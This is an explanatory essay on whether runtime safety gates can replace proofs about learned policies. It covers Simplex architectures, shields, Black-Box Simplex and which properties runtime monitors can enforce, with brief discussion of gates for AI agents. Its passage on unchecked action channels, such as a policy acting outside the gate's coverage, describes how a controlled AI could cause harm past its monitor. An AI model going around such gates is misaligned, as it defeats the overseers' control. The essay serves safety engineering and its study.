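# Whether checking actions at runtime can replace verifying a learned policy in advance

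## Two ways to make a learned controller safe: proving the policy or checking its actions

A learned controller is a program that chooses actions for a machine or software system based on training instead of hand-written rules. It may fly a drone, regulate an artificial pancreas or issue commands to a computer. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train one. The controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts itself to earn higher rewards later. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The policy is usually a neural network.

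This procedure does not guarantee safe behaviour. Designers can deduct reward for dangerous actions, but even a fully trained agent may still choose one, as Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Testing provides only limited assurance. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but that estimate may no longer hold if human drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars.

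Engineers who want a stronger guarantee can try to prove before deployment that the policy never causes harm. Or they can leave the policy unproved and add a smaller component that checks each action before it takes effect.

### What a safety proof refers to

A proof about a controller always involves two other mathematical objects. One is the *world model*, a description of how the environment responds to actions. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) write it as x′ = f(x, u, d) in *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods from control engineering. The present state of the system and its surroundings is x, the action is u, and the next state is x′. The disturbance d stands for everything the designer cannot predict exactly, such as wind, motor wear or errors in the model. A cautious designer lets d take any value in a set of possibilities and requires the controller to be safe for all of them. A model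 that includes every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more, is called an *over-approximation*.

The other object is the *safety specification*, a formal statement of what must never happen. In the simplest case, it is a set of forbidden states, the failure set F, that the system must never enter, such as a drone touching a wall or a car being off the highway. It can also include timing rules, such as requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once opened. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, defines a safety specification more generally as one whose every violation is complete after a finite stretch of behaviour and can't be undone by anything the system does later. Where an absolute ban is unrealistic, the specification can instead bound the probability of ever entering F. Hsu and colleagues find such a bound acceptable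 for a robot vacuum cleaner but much more troublesome for a car, because the rare events the bound leaves out may be fatal.

The world model only has to describe what matters for safety. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a controller that must learn to run a hot-water tank using little energy. The controller has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because nobody knows this exactly in advance. But to keep the tank from overflowing or running dry, the model needs only the tank's capacity of 100 litres and the flow limits, which are at most 1 litre per second out and between 1 and 2 litres per second in while the valve is open.

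### Proving the policy in advance

*Offline verification* is a proof, made before deployment, that the policy meets the specification in every state the world model allows it to reach. A proof about the network alone needs no world model because it covers only inputs and outputs, for example that the output is "brake" whenever the measured distance is below ten metres. Proving that the vehicle never hits the obstacle also requires a model of how those outputs affect the world. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) therefore treats the two kinds of proof as separate fields of research, each with its own competition for software tools.

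One standard technique starts from the set of all permitted initial states and computes the set of all actions the network could output for them. It then applies the world model to get the set of all possible next states, checks that this set does not touch F, and repeats the process for each later step. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes the NNV tool, which carries such sets through a network layer by layer, either exactly or as an over-approximation. Exact sets come to require a lot of computation. Over-approximate sets require less, but they can grow until they overlap F even though the real system would never reach it, which makes the check inconclusive.

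*Closing the Loop* (2026) tested a new verifier, CLIPPER, on a standard suite of 12 problems drawn from nine systems with neural controllers. Among the largest were an aircraft model with 12 state variables and an attitude-control problem with six. CLIPPER solved both, while CORA, an established tool, gave inconclusive results. This is progress, but these are small physical systems with known equations. Verifying a car that steers by camera would also require a world model that describes what the camera sees.

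### Checking one action at a time

The alternative is a *gate*, which receives the current state and each action the policy proposes, then allows, blocks or replaces the action. When the gate blocks an action, a *fallback* takes over. The fallback is a simple controller or a stored plan, such as "brake as hard as possible".

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting method, bubble sort, but cannot verify a complicated fast one. They can still use the fast one safely if a small verified component allows it only to rearrange the items in a list, then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and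 Sha remarks that the guarantee would hold even if a human did the sorting. Checking one answer is far easier than proving that a program sorts every list correctly.

Sha also observes that control is harder than sorting in one respect, because there may be no way to tell whether a command to an aircraft or a motor is correct. But it is enough to establish that the simple controller can still handle the state after the command.

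Offline verification must prove that if the policy chooses every action, the system stays outside F at every future moment, from every permitted starting state and under every sequence of disturbances. The gate checks only the current state x and the proposed action u. For every disturbance d in the model, the next state f(x, u, d) must be one from which the fallback can keep the system outside F. The gate's check therefore involves only the policy's latest output, while the offline proof involves the whole policy, with all its parameters.

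Gates can still require a lot of computation. Some designs work out the answers for all combinations of state and action beforehand, and *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) points out that the effort grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper's method runs during operation and examines only the states the system could reach in the near future. Both approaches analyze the environment and the available actions, but not the network that will choose among them.

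### Why the next state is not enough

The most obvious gate, which predicts the next state and refuses the action if that state lies in F, is useless for a system with inertia. An action can look harmless when the system takes it and still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it, which is already unsafe though it is not yet in a failure state. Alshiekh and colleagues use a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before any sensor could register a fall.

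Wind can cause the same problem as inertia. In an example from Koenighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone moves over a grid of city blocks in a south-west wind. In one cell next to a building, the wind can push the drone into the wall whether it heads north or east. The drone is still intact in that cell, but a gate should have kept it from going there.

The gate therefore has to check whether the system can still be kept safe after an action. A state is *recoverable* if some available sequence of actions from it keeps the system safe from then on. An action is acceptable if every state it may lead to is recoverable.

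In practice, a gate uses a narrower test that considers one particular fallback rather than every possible escape. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of this test that several methods share. The gate simulates the policy for one short interval and the fallback after that. It allows the action if the simulated path avoids every forbidden state and ends in a region where the fallback can hold the system indefinitely. The end region matters because the simulation covers only a limited time. For a road vehicle, the region can simply be the states in which the vehicle is stopped short of the obstacle.

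### A vehicle and its gate

A vehicle on a straight track travels at 10 m/s towards a fixed obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², but it cannot steer. It receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. The specification is that it never hits the obstacle, and the fallback is full braking.

A vehicle braking fully at rate b from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2b), the formula that Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) use for a ground rover in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. At 10 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², that distance is 100/10 = 10 m. Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration a when the obstacle is D metres away. After a tenth of a second at that acceleration, the speed will be v + 0.1a and the remaining distance D − 0.1v − 0.005a. The runtime check allows the action only if the vehicle could still stop within that remaining distance from its new speed.

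If the policy outputs the full acceleration of 2 m/s² at a distance of 11.5 m, the vehicle would cover 1.01 m during the interval and reach 10.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 10.40 m, and 10.49 m would remain, so the gate allows the action. If the policy then outputs further acceleration, the gate blocks it, the brakes come on, and the vehicle stops about 9 cm from the obstacle.

At 11.4 m, the same request would leave 10.39 m, less than the 10.40 m needed to stop, so the gate rejects it and brakes. Because the vehicle has not sped up, it stops in 10 m, with 1.4 m to spare.

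A gate that checked only the next state would not prevent the crash. Suppose the policy holds 10 m/s starting 11.4 m from the obstacle. Each command moves the vehicle one metre closer, and the first eleven pass because there is still no collision after each of them. The twelfth fails with 0.4 m left, where full braking would slow the vehicle only to about 9.8 m/s before impact. The crash became unavoidable after the second command, when the distance fell below 10 m, but the gate approved nine more. Checking two or three steps ahead would not help much either, since a full stop takes two seconds, or twenty commands.

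An offline proof for this vehicle would have to show that the policy starts to brake in time from every permitted combination of distance and speed. If the network accelerates in even one situation where it should brake, and the vehicle can reach that situation with too little distance left to stop, the proof fails. The gate compares two numbers ten times a second and doesn't require knowing where the network makes such errors, but it does require the brakes to deliver the 5 m/s² that its calculation assumes.

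The states a gate treats as recoverable also depend on its fallback. In the example, a vehicle that could swerve might escape from 9 m away, but a gate whose only fallback is braking has to treat that state as unrecoverable and keep the vehicle out of it.

### Three traditions with one structure

Engineers developed this arrangement along three main lines. The oldest is the *Simplex architecture*, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. It did not involve learning. Manufacturers were afraid to install improved control software because a single error could halt production, and Simplex let them try new software on a running plant with a trusted controller ready to take over. The developers demonstrated it by balancing an inverted pendulum and inviting the audience to put arbitrary bugs into the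 control program. In the original scheme, the trusted controller kept control once it had taken over. Phan and colleagues replaced the new software with a neural network, added rules for handing control back to it, and trained it further while the trusted controller was in charge.

*Shields* come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Researchers first developed them for reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs, and Alshiekh and colleagues brought them to reinforcement learning in 2018. A shield can replace a bad action after the learner has chosen it, or give the learner a list of acceptable actions beforehand. *Safety filters* come from control engineering and mostly deal with continuous motion. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), for instance, applies one to autonomous and driver-assisted racing.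 Some filters switch to the fallback, as the vehicle's gate does. Others change the command as little as possible. At 11.4 m, a gate that picked the nearest acceptable action would reduce the acceleration from 2 to about 1.93 m/s² without braking.

Similar designs often go by different names. Simplex calls the policy the advanced controller, the gate the decision module, and the fallback the baseline controller. Hsu and colleagues found that the many kinds of filter they reviewed share a modular structure, with one part that monitors and another that intervenes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) keeps that division, and *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) applies it to language models, though without a formal guarantee.

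### The question

Suppose engineers have verified the gate by proving, relative to a stated world model, that it never allows an action after which the fallback could fail to keep the system safe. They have proved nothing about the policy, which may be badly trained or may have changed recently.

Sha's sorting example needs no proof about the fast program, because the check covers everything required of a sorted list and bubble sort takes over if the check fails. A short induction extends this result to controllers when safety is the only requirement. But people also want a controller to do its task, and a vehicle that never moves would meet the safety specification without doing so. The question is therefore whether any proof about the policy is still needed once the gate is verified, and if so, for what.

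## The argument that a verified gate makes the policy's correctness unnecessary

After developers retrain a neural network, earlier proofs about it no longer apply, but a proof about a gate stays valid whichever network proposes the actions, as long as the gate, its world model and its specification stay the same. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this promise *separation*. The safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, is based on the gate, so developers can update or replace the policy without repeating the argument. This matters because new versions of learned components arrive faster than engineers can recertify the whole system. According to the same paper, however, nobody had stated precisely when separation holds, and one widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for it.

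### Who makes the claim

The claim appears in the plans for a research programme that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, launched in 2024. The programme aimed to build "gatekeepers" that would keep AI agents within agreed specifications. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the plan. Its main route was a form of offline verification, in which researchers would train a network that is easy to verify, then prove a bound on the probability that it causes harm.

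Objective TA2(d), on training policies, added another route. Instead of one network certified for every situation, the system could contain a verifier fast enough to run in real time. Dalrymple expected this to help most where checking every case in advance would take exponential computation, and cited the Black-Box Simplex Architecture, a 2022 design, as the example. In the same passage, Dalrymple also recommended runtime checks even for a network that already has an offline proof, because they can reveal that the real environment has departed from the model. The thesis thus presents runtime verification both as a supplement to a proof about the policy and as an alternative to one, and only the alternative would make the policy's correctness unnecessary.

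Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, applies this argument to large models in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann's reply to sceptics. He accepts that proofs about transformers, the networks behind language models, are unlikely to be practical. His gatekeeper lets the AI system compute in any way, but allows a solution to affect the world only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. Checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one. Ammann also agrees with critics that reasoning about the weights of large models is intractable, and bases the guarantee on the formal world model instead.

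ARIA has since stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of the programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway. ARIA widened its toolkit beyond the control of physical systems to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

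By May 2026 Ammann was directing the programme. The new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also drops the hope of a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The thesis keeps runtime monitoring as "defense-in-depth", an extra layer that compares incoming observations with the model. An application may still combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with the behaviour of all three certified together. ARIA attributes the changes to the pace of AI progress and the poor prospects for agreement. Neither reason bears on whether a gate can replace a proof about the policy.

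### How Black-Box Simplex works

The original Simplex architecture needs a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey, describes another approach that drops this requirement. The system calculates safe trajectories while it runs and can return to the latest one at any time. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) developed a version of this approach and proved two theorems about it in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. "CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software.

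Their design has a policy, a gate and a second controller that drafts escape plans, here called the planner. Nobody has verified the policy or the planner. The gate always stores one plan, a finite list of commands. Each time step runs as follows.

1. The policy reads the state x and proposes a single command.
2. The planner drafts a new plan. Its first command must be the one the policy proposed, and the remaining commands are the planner's attempt to bring the system to safety afterwards.
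3. The gate checks the draft. If the draft passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, the gate discards it and keeps the stored plan.
4. The gate sends the first command of the stored plan to the machine and removes it from the list. If only one command is left, the gate keeps it and sends it again at every later step.
5. The system moves to its next state f(x, u, d), where u is the command sent.

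Step 3 checks the plan for *permanent safety*. A plan is permanently safe from a given state if the gate can send its commands in order, then repeat the last one forever, and the system will satisfy its constraints at every later step under every disturbance in the model. A finite plan can meet this requirement if it ends in a state where repeating the last command remains safe, such as with a car parked at the roadside.

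The vehicle is again on its track, 11.5 m from the obstacle, and the policy proposes to accelerate. The planner drafts one command to accelerate followed by 21 commands to brake. The gate simulates the draft. In the simulation, the vehicle stops just short of the obstacle and the last braking command holds it there, so the draft passes. The vehicle then accelerates for a tenth of a second, while the 21 braking commands stay in storage.

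If the policy then proposes to accelerate again, the gate rejects the draft and sends the first stored braking command. It would do the same if the planner crashed or drafted a plan that braked too gently. The gate doesn't have to compute an escape during an emergency because it checked one a step earlier.

The planner makes a new plan at every step, and the machine goes back to following the policy's command as soon as a plan passes the check.

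### The safety theorem

Mehmood and colleagues call a gate *correct* if it accepts only plans that are permanently safe from the current state. They prove that a system with a correct gate satisfies its constraints at every step, whatever the policy and the planner output, provided that it starts with a stored plan that is permanently safe from the initial state.

The proof is by induction over time steps. At the start, the stored plan is permanently safe by hypothesis. Suppose it is permanently safe at step i. The gate either keeps the plan or replaces it with a draft, and a correct gate accepts only permanently safe drafts, so the stored plan is still permanently safe after the check. The gate then sends the plan's first command. By the definition of permanent safety, the next state satisfies the constraints under every disturbance in the model, and the rest of the plan is permanently safe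 from that state. The rest of the plan becomes the stored plan at step i + 1, which completes the induction.

This proof uses the policy only as the source of the first command in a draft that the gate can reject. The policy's correctness is unnecessary in the sense that the proof would hold unchanged if a random number generator supplied the commands.

### When the policy keeps control

A gate that rejects every draft also counts as correct, and it would leave the system on its initial plan forever. The second theorem therefore concerns transparency. It gives three conditions under which the machine follows the policy's own command at every step:

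- Each command the policy proposes is *recoverable*, which means that a permanently safe plan exists from the state it leads to.
- The planner is *optimal*: whenever a permanently safe plan begins with the policy's command, the planner finds one.
- The gate is *optimal*: it accepts every permanently safe plan and no others.

The proof follows a single command from the policy through the five steps. Because the command is recoverable, at least one permanently safe plan begins with it. The optimal planner finds such a plan, the optimal gate accepts it, and the gate sends the plan's first command, which is the policy's command.

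A policy that often proposes unrecoverable commands will therefore often lose control to the stored plan, though it cannot cause a violation. Keeping control also depends on the planner finding an escape and the gate accepting it, so even an excellent policy can lose control. The robot simulations described below used a numerical optimiser that does not guarantee the best solution, so the planner could miss an escape that existed. A gate that over-approximates the system's behaviour will also reject some safe plans.

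### The simulations

Mehmood and colleagues presented the design at a NASA symposium in 2022 with two sets of simulations. In one set, robots started at rest around a circle of radius 10, and each had to reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of another. Both the policy and the planner chose commands by numerical optimisation, and the researchers cut the number of iterations so that both would sometimes fail.

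With seven robots, the planner drafted crossing paths at step 11. The gate rejected the draft, and the researchers then kept the policy from taking control again, to show that the stored plan alone would keep the robots apart. With twelve robots and normal switching, the gate rejected ten drafts. Every robot still reached its target, and the smallest separation between robots was 1.724.

The other set used a detailed model of the F-16 fighter, with 16 state variables per aircraft. The aircraft started around a large circle, and the policy sent each one straight across, which would have caused a collision in the middle. The planner used neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft with an original lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes. ACAS Xu's designers had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft. The researchers compared Black-Box Simplex,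 with a limit of 1,500 feet, against the same networks steering the aircraft without a gate.

| Aircraft | Closest approach without the gate | Closest approach with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

A horizontal separation under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but sent the aircraft on wide detours. The gate let them fly closer to the policy's straight-line routes. With fifteen aircraft, the traffic formed a kind of roundabout, which nobody had programmed. In a run with seven aircraft, the researchers lowered the separation limit from 1,500 feet to 1,000 and then to 500 by changing a setting in the gate. With the networks alone, each change would have required recomputing the original system and retraining the networks.

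These results support the theorem's logic, because two unreliable controllers and a reliable check together produced safe behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about real aircraft, because the gate predicted each flight with the same equations that generated it. The fifteen aircraft cleared the limit by half a foot, so a position error of one foot could have hidden a violation. Close margins are typical of a gate that intervenes only when it must, and designers have to build any allowance for error into the limit or the model.

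The checks took far less time than the 300 milliseconds between the robots' commands. When Mehmood and colleagues repeated the seven-robot case with uncertain positions and velocities, a laptop took about 1.5 milliseconds to calculate all the states the robots might reach. With random disturbances at each step, it took about 2 milliseconds.

But this was a test of speed over about a dozen steps, and permanent safety is harder to establish under such disturbances. The disturbance could change a velocity component by up to 0.02 at each step, and the top speed was 2, so a hundred steps of the worst disturbance could stop a robot and begin to turn it back towards the others. A plan that ends with the robots coasting apart is permanently safe without disturbances, but not with these, because it is a fixed list of commands and can't correct for drift.

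Computing time is tighter for the aircraft. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the aircraft receive commands every two seconds. One processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn would cover only about seven seconds of flight between commands, whereas crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. Fifteen processors working in parallel would cover about 110 seconds. When a check runs out of time, the stored plan takes over, so slow computing takes control away from the policy before it reduces safety.

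### Is a short horizon enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have objected that useful proofs about complex systems will cover only a short time into the future. Ammann uses Black-Box Simplex to argue that such proofs would be enough. The policy only has to keep the system in states from which the backup controller can recover, and a check over as few as two time steps can establish that. If the policy is about to take the system out of those states, the backup takes over on the next step.

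The reply is right about the policy, since each check covers only the policy's next command. But each check also covers the plan that follows that command, and that plan has to remain safe indefinitely. To approve a command lasting a tenth of a second, the vehicle's gate has to check two seconds of braking and then establish that the vehicle can stay where it stops. Ammann's two-step check is possible only if somebody has already worked out which states are recoverable. In Black-Box Simplex, the gate determines recoverability at runtime, one plan at a time.

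The world model also has to be right for as long as the system runs, even if each check covers only a short period. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 99 per cent for ten steps and 37 per cent for a thousand. A vehicle that receives ten commands a second reaches a thousand steps in 100 seconds. The true probability of safety may be much higher, because many modelling errors are harmless, but the guarantee weakens the longer the system runs.

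Ammann also uses the architecture to answer the objection that nobody can specify safety well enough, arguing that engineers can check whether the system stays recoverable instead of defining safety as a whole. That makes the check on the policy easier, but it still requires a specification, because someone has to decide which states are forbidden before anyone can determine which are recoverable.

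### The premises of the argument

Written out in full, the argument has seven premises.

1. When the system starts, the gate holds a plan that is permanently safe from the initial state.
2. The gate accepts a new plan only if it is permanently safe according to the world model.
3. The world model includes every behaviour the real system can show.
4. The gate knows the current state, or knows a set of states that contains it and checks the plan for all of them.
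5. Every action that could lead to a violation passes through the gate.
6. The gate finishes each check before the next command is due, or else sends the next command of the stored plan.
7. The specification covers the harms that people want to prevent.

If all seven premises hold, the system never causes those harms, whatever the policy proposes. None of the premises requires the policy to be correct. The safety theorem proves that safety follows from the premises, but it does not prove any of them. The first two are hypotheses of the theorem, and most of the others are built into its definitions.

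**The initial plan.** The theorem makes this premise much easier to meet, because engineers have to supply a permanently safe plan only once and the induction provides one at every later step. For robots at rest, the initial plan was to stay still, and for the F-16s it was to fly in clockwise circles forever. The premise is harder to meet if the gate has to take over a machine that is already in a dangerous situation.

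Engineers have to prove separately for each gate that its check is correct, and mistakes are easy to make. The robots' gate accepted a plan if the robots kept their distance throughout it and their straight paths from the end of the plan onward did not cross. Mehmood and colleagues state that such robots will never collide afterwards, but this isn't always true. Suppose one robot is moving east at speed 2 and another, 5 units further east and 1 unit north of its path, is drifting slowly north. Their paths never cross, yet the first robot passes about 1 unit from the second, well below the required 1.7. The aircraft test required the distance between every pair to have been growing for several seconds. That rule is better because two objects moving in straight lines at constant speed keep separating once they have begun to.

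The theorem defines the next state as f(x, u, d), so it assumes the world model matches reality, but in practice the two can differ. For example, the F-16 model has no variable for fuel, so it treats flying in circles forever as safe. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an accurate model, but they don't consider this a heavy burden, since conventional offline methods need one too. Ammann argues that the model need not be exact as long as it over-approximates what can happen.

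The theorem assumes that the gate receives the true state x, but a real gate has to estimate x from sensors. If the gate calculates with a distance of 11 m when the vehicle is 10 m from the obstacle, a correct check can approve a fatal command. The robot calculation with uncertain positions allows for this by checking every state within the known error bound. The premise then becomes that the error stays within that bound.

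A sceptic commenting under Ammann's post praised runtime monitoring but argued that it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. However, the guarantee holds only if the premises about the model and the state are true, and a monitor can detect that one of them has failed.

**Coverage of actions.** The theorem assumes that the policy can affect the world only through the command u, which the gate controls. Engineers have to build the real system so that this is true. If the gate checks only throttle and brakes, but a driving policy can also flash the headlights to signal another driver to cross, the policy can cause a crash through an unchecked action.

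The formal steps do not model time. Mehmood and colleagues handle late results in the design, by limiting how long the policy, the planner and the gate's calculation may take. They also suggest running the policy and the planner on separate hardware, so that a crash in either cannot stop the rest of the system. With these measures, engineers can build the system to meet the premise, provided the small program that enforces the limits and sends the stored commands always runs on time.

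The theorem guarantees only the constraints as written. For the robots, the constraint applied only at each time step, every 0.3 seconds, so two robots moving at top speed in opposite directions could satisfy it at two successive steps and still come within about 1.6 units of each other in between. A designer can correct that with a slightly larger limit, but no proof about the gate can determine which harms the constraints should cover.

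An offline proof about the policy would also need an adequate world model, a good specification and, if the policy acts on measurements, a sound treatment of sensor error, so objections to those premises count about equally against both approaches. Engineers who choose the gate do without a proof covering every output of the network, but they have to establish an initial plan, a correct checker, full coverage of actions and reliable timing. For the vehicle on its track, those four tasks amount to a stopping-distance formula, a simulation of the brakes and control over which commands reach the wheels.

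## Which properties a gate can enforce and which need a proof about the policy

The safety theorem for Black-Box Simplex covers only constraints that the system must satisfy at every step. People also want other things from a controller. A delivery drone should reach its destination, a payment agent should confirm each transfer, and a program that screens loan applications should give equally qualified people the same answer. Computer security researchers faced the same problem with untrusted programs and worked out which requirements a runtime check can enforce.

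### Safety and liveness

A *run* is the sequence of actions or states a system goes through from its start, and it may go on forever. Alshiekh and colleagues define a *safety property* as one that a run can violate only through a *bad prefix*, a finite beginning that violates the property however the run continues. For the vehicle on its track, a run up to the moment of impact is a bad prefix. For the rule "send no messages after reading a file", a bad prefix ends with the first message sent after a read.

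A *liveness property* has no bad prefixes. A drone may still reach its destination however long it has circled, so no finite observation can show that it never will. Many everyday requirements, such as arriving without touching a wall, combine safety with liveness. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, cite a theorem that every requirement on single runs combines a safety property and a liveness property.

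### Monitors that can only stop a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it if its next step would break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that meet three conditions. Each run must satisfy or violate the rule by itself, because the monitor observes only one run. A run with an unacceptable beginning must violate the rule whatever follows, because the monitor has no information about later steps and the program may stop at any time. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to reject a bad run by some finite point.

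This result does not cover compilers and theorem provers. They analyse the program itself and can deduce facts about all its possible runs, as an offline proof about a policy does.

The monitor needs only two internal states to enforce the rule about files and messages. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and from then on halts the program if the program tries to send a message. Whether a message is allowed depends on what came before it, so the gate has to track the relevant history as well as the current state of the world.

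Schneider also considers a seller whom a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering it, but can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may do nothing.

Removing runs from a system never breaks a safety property. Designers can therefore enforce a stricter rule than they need, though the monitor will block some acceptable behaviour. They can also use several monitors together, and the program will satisfy all the rules.

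### Holding actions back

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others, as well as halt the program. In its example, a customer at a market must pay for apples either before or after taking them. If the customer takes apples first, the monitor holds that action back until the customer pays, then releases both actions together. If the customer does something else instead of paying, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the purchase.

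With this method, a monitor can enforce any requirement on finite runs, provided a program can determine whether a given run is acceptable. The monitor withholds actions until the sequence so far is acceptable, then releases them.

Runs that never end are harder. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives the example of a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program could open resource 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2 and continue like this forever. It eventually closes each resource, but after the first step at least one is always open. A monitor that held back the actions until every resource was closed would therefore never release them.

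The method also requires the program to carry on as if its actions had taken effect. A monitor can't hold back an email if the program needs the reply before it can continue. Holding back a steering command isn't useful either, because the command may be wrong a second later. Ligatti and colleagues proved that even a monitor that can suppress and insert actions enforces only safety properties if it has to let each action of an acceptable run pass before considering the next one.

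That result assumes the program might attempt any sequence of actions. If engineers have already restricted what the program can do, a monitor may be able to enforce more properties. Ligatti and colleagues consider a rule that no resource may remain open when a program exits. If a tool has already inserted the closing commands at every exit, the monitor can safely let the program open resources. Establishing facts about a policy in advance can likewise let its gate guarantee more.

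### Ray's theorem for irreversible actions

*What Can Be Enforced* (Ray, 2026) studies gates for software agents that send emails, move money and call other programs. Before an action takes effect, the gate can allow it, block it or substitute another. Nobody can undo an action after it takes effect.

Ray sets two conditions for a gate. It is *sound* if the actions it lets through never form a bad prefix, whatever the policy proposes, and *transparent* if it leaves every action unchanged whenever the policy's proposals form an acceptable run. The theorem covers any requirement that at least one run satisfies. A gate can meet both conditions for such a requirement exactly when the requirement is a safety property and a program can decide, from the history and the facts available to the gate, whether a finite sequence of actions is still free of bad prefixes.

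A gate enforces a safety property by keeping track of the actions so far and blocking any action that would complete a bad prefix. An acceptable run contains no such action, so the gate leaves it unchanged.

Ray's own example, the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, illustrates the argument in the other direction. Suppose a policy pays and then browses a catalogue forever. This run violates the rule but has no bad prefix, because the policy could still confirm at any time.

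- When the policy proposes the payment, the gate must allow it. The run "pay, then confirm" is acceptable, and blocking the payment would disturb it.
- When the policy proposes to browse, the gate must allow that too, because "pay, browse, then confirm" is also acceptable.
- The same reasoning applies at every later step. The gate has the same history before it as in some acceptable run, so it must make the same decision.

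The gate therefore lets the whole violating run through, and it cannot reverse the payment. The same argument proves the general case. If a requirement is not a safety property, some run violates it even though every beginning of that run could also begin an acceptable one, and a transparent gate has to allow all of those beginnings.

The argument still holds if the gate randomises its decisions. It also holds if the gate substitutes actions, because replacing "browse" with "confirm" would alter an acceptable run. A designer can choose a different rule, such as requiring a confirmation before each payment. This rule is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it, but it forbids the run "pay, then confirm", which the original rule allowed.

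Many useful rules meet the theorem's conditions. Ray's examples include a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access. To enforce the cap, the gate keeps one running total per recipient per day. A rule against emailing personal information to strangers is also a safety property, but the gate needs a reliable way to tell whether a message contains such information, and in practice it has to use a fallible classifier.

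The rules themselves can also be hard to check. Ray proves that if a rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no algorithm can decide for every rule set whether it would ever block anything. An algorithm can decide this for a more limited language that still covers caps and revocations.

In Ray's model, blocking an action has no effect on the outside world, so blocking never completes a bad prefix. A gate on bank transfers can likewise wait and block only the transfer that would exceed the cap. A moving vehicle keeps moving even when its gate blocks an action, so the gate has to check beforehand that the vehicle could still recover after each action it allows.

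### Deadlines

Putting a time limit on a liveness property turns it into a safety property. If the agent must confirm each payment within an hour, any run in which an hour passes without confirmation has a bad prefix. But a gate that can only refuse actions can't enforce the rule. Schneider gives the example of a requirement that no user wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, which halting the program can't enforce because time keeps passing. If the limit counts program steps instead of seconds, halting the program is enough.

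Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built this difference into the theory. They separate actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as clock ticks. They then compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. A monitor can enforce this by observing the failure, counting ticks and blocking logins.
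- The system must deliver within three time units of each request. After the request and three ticks, the run is still acceptable. A fourth tick without a delivery violates the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent it.

Their revised definition of safety therefore excludes violations that an unpreventable event brings about.

A gate with an active fallback can also ensure that some actions happen in time. The vehicle's gate, for example, applies the brakes itself if the policy would otherwise brake too late. If a verified fallback can make a delivery in one time unit, the gate can give the policy two units to act and then take over. The guarantee depends on the fallback being able to do the task. If no such fallback exists, someone has to prove that the policy will act in time.

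### Requirements on sets of runs

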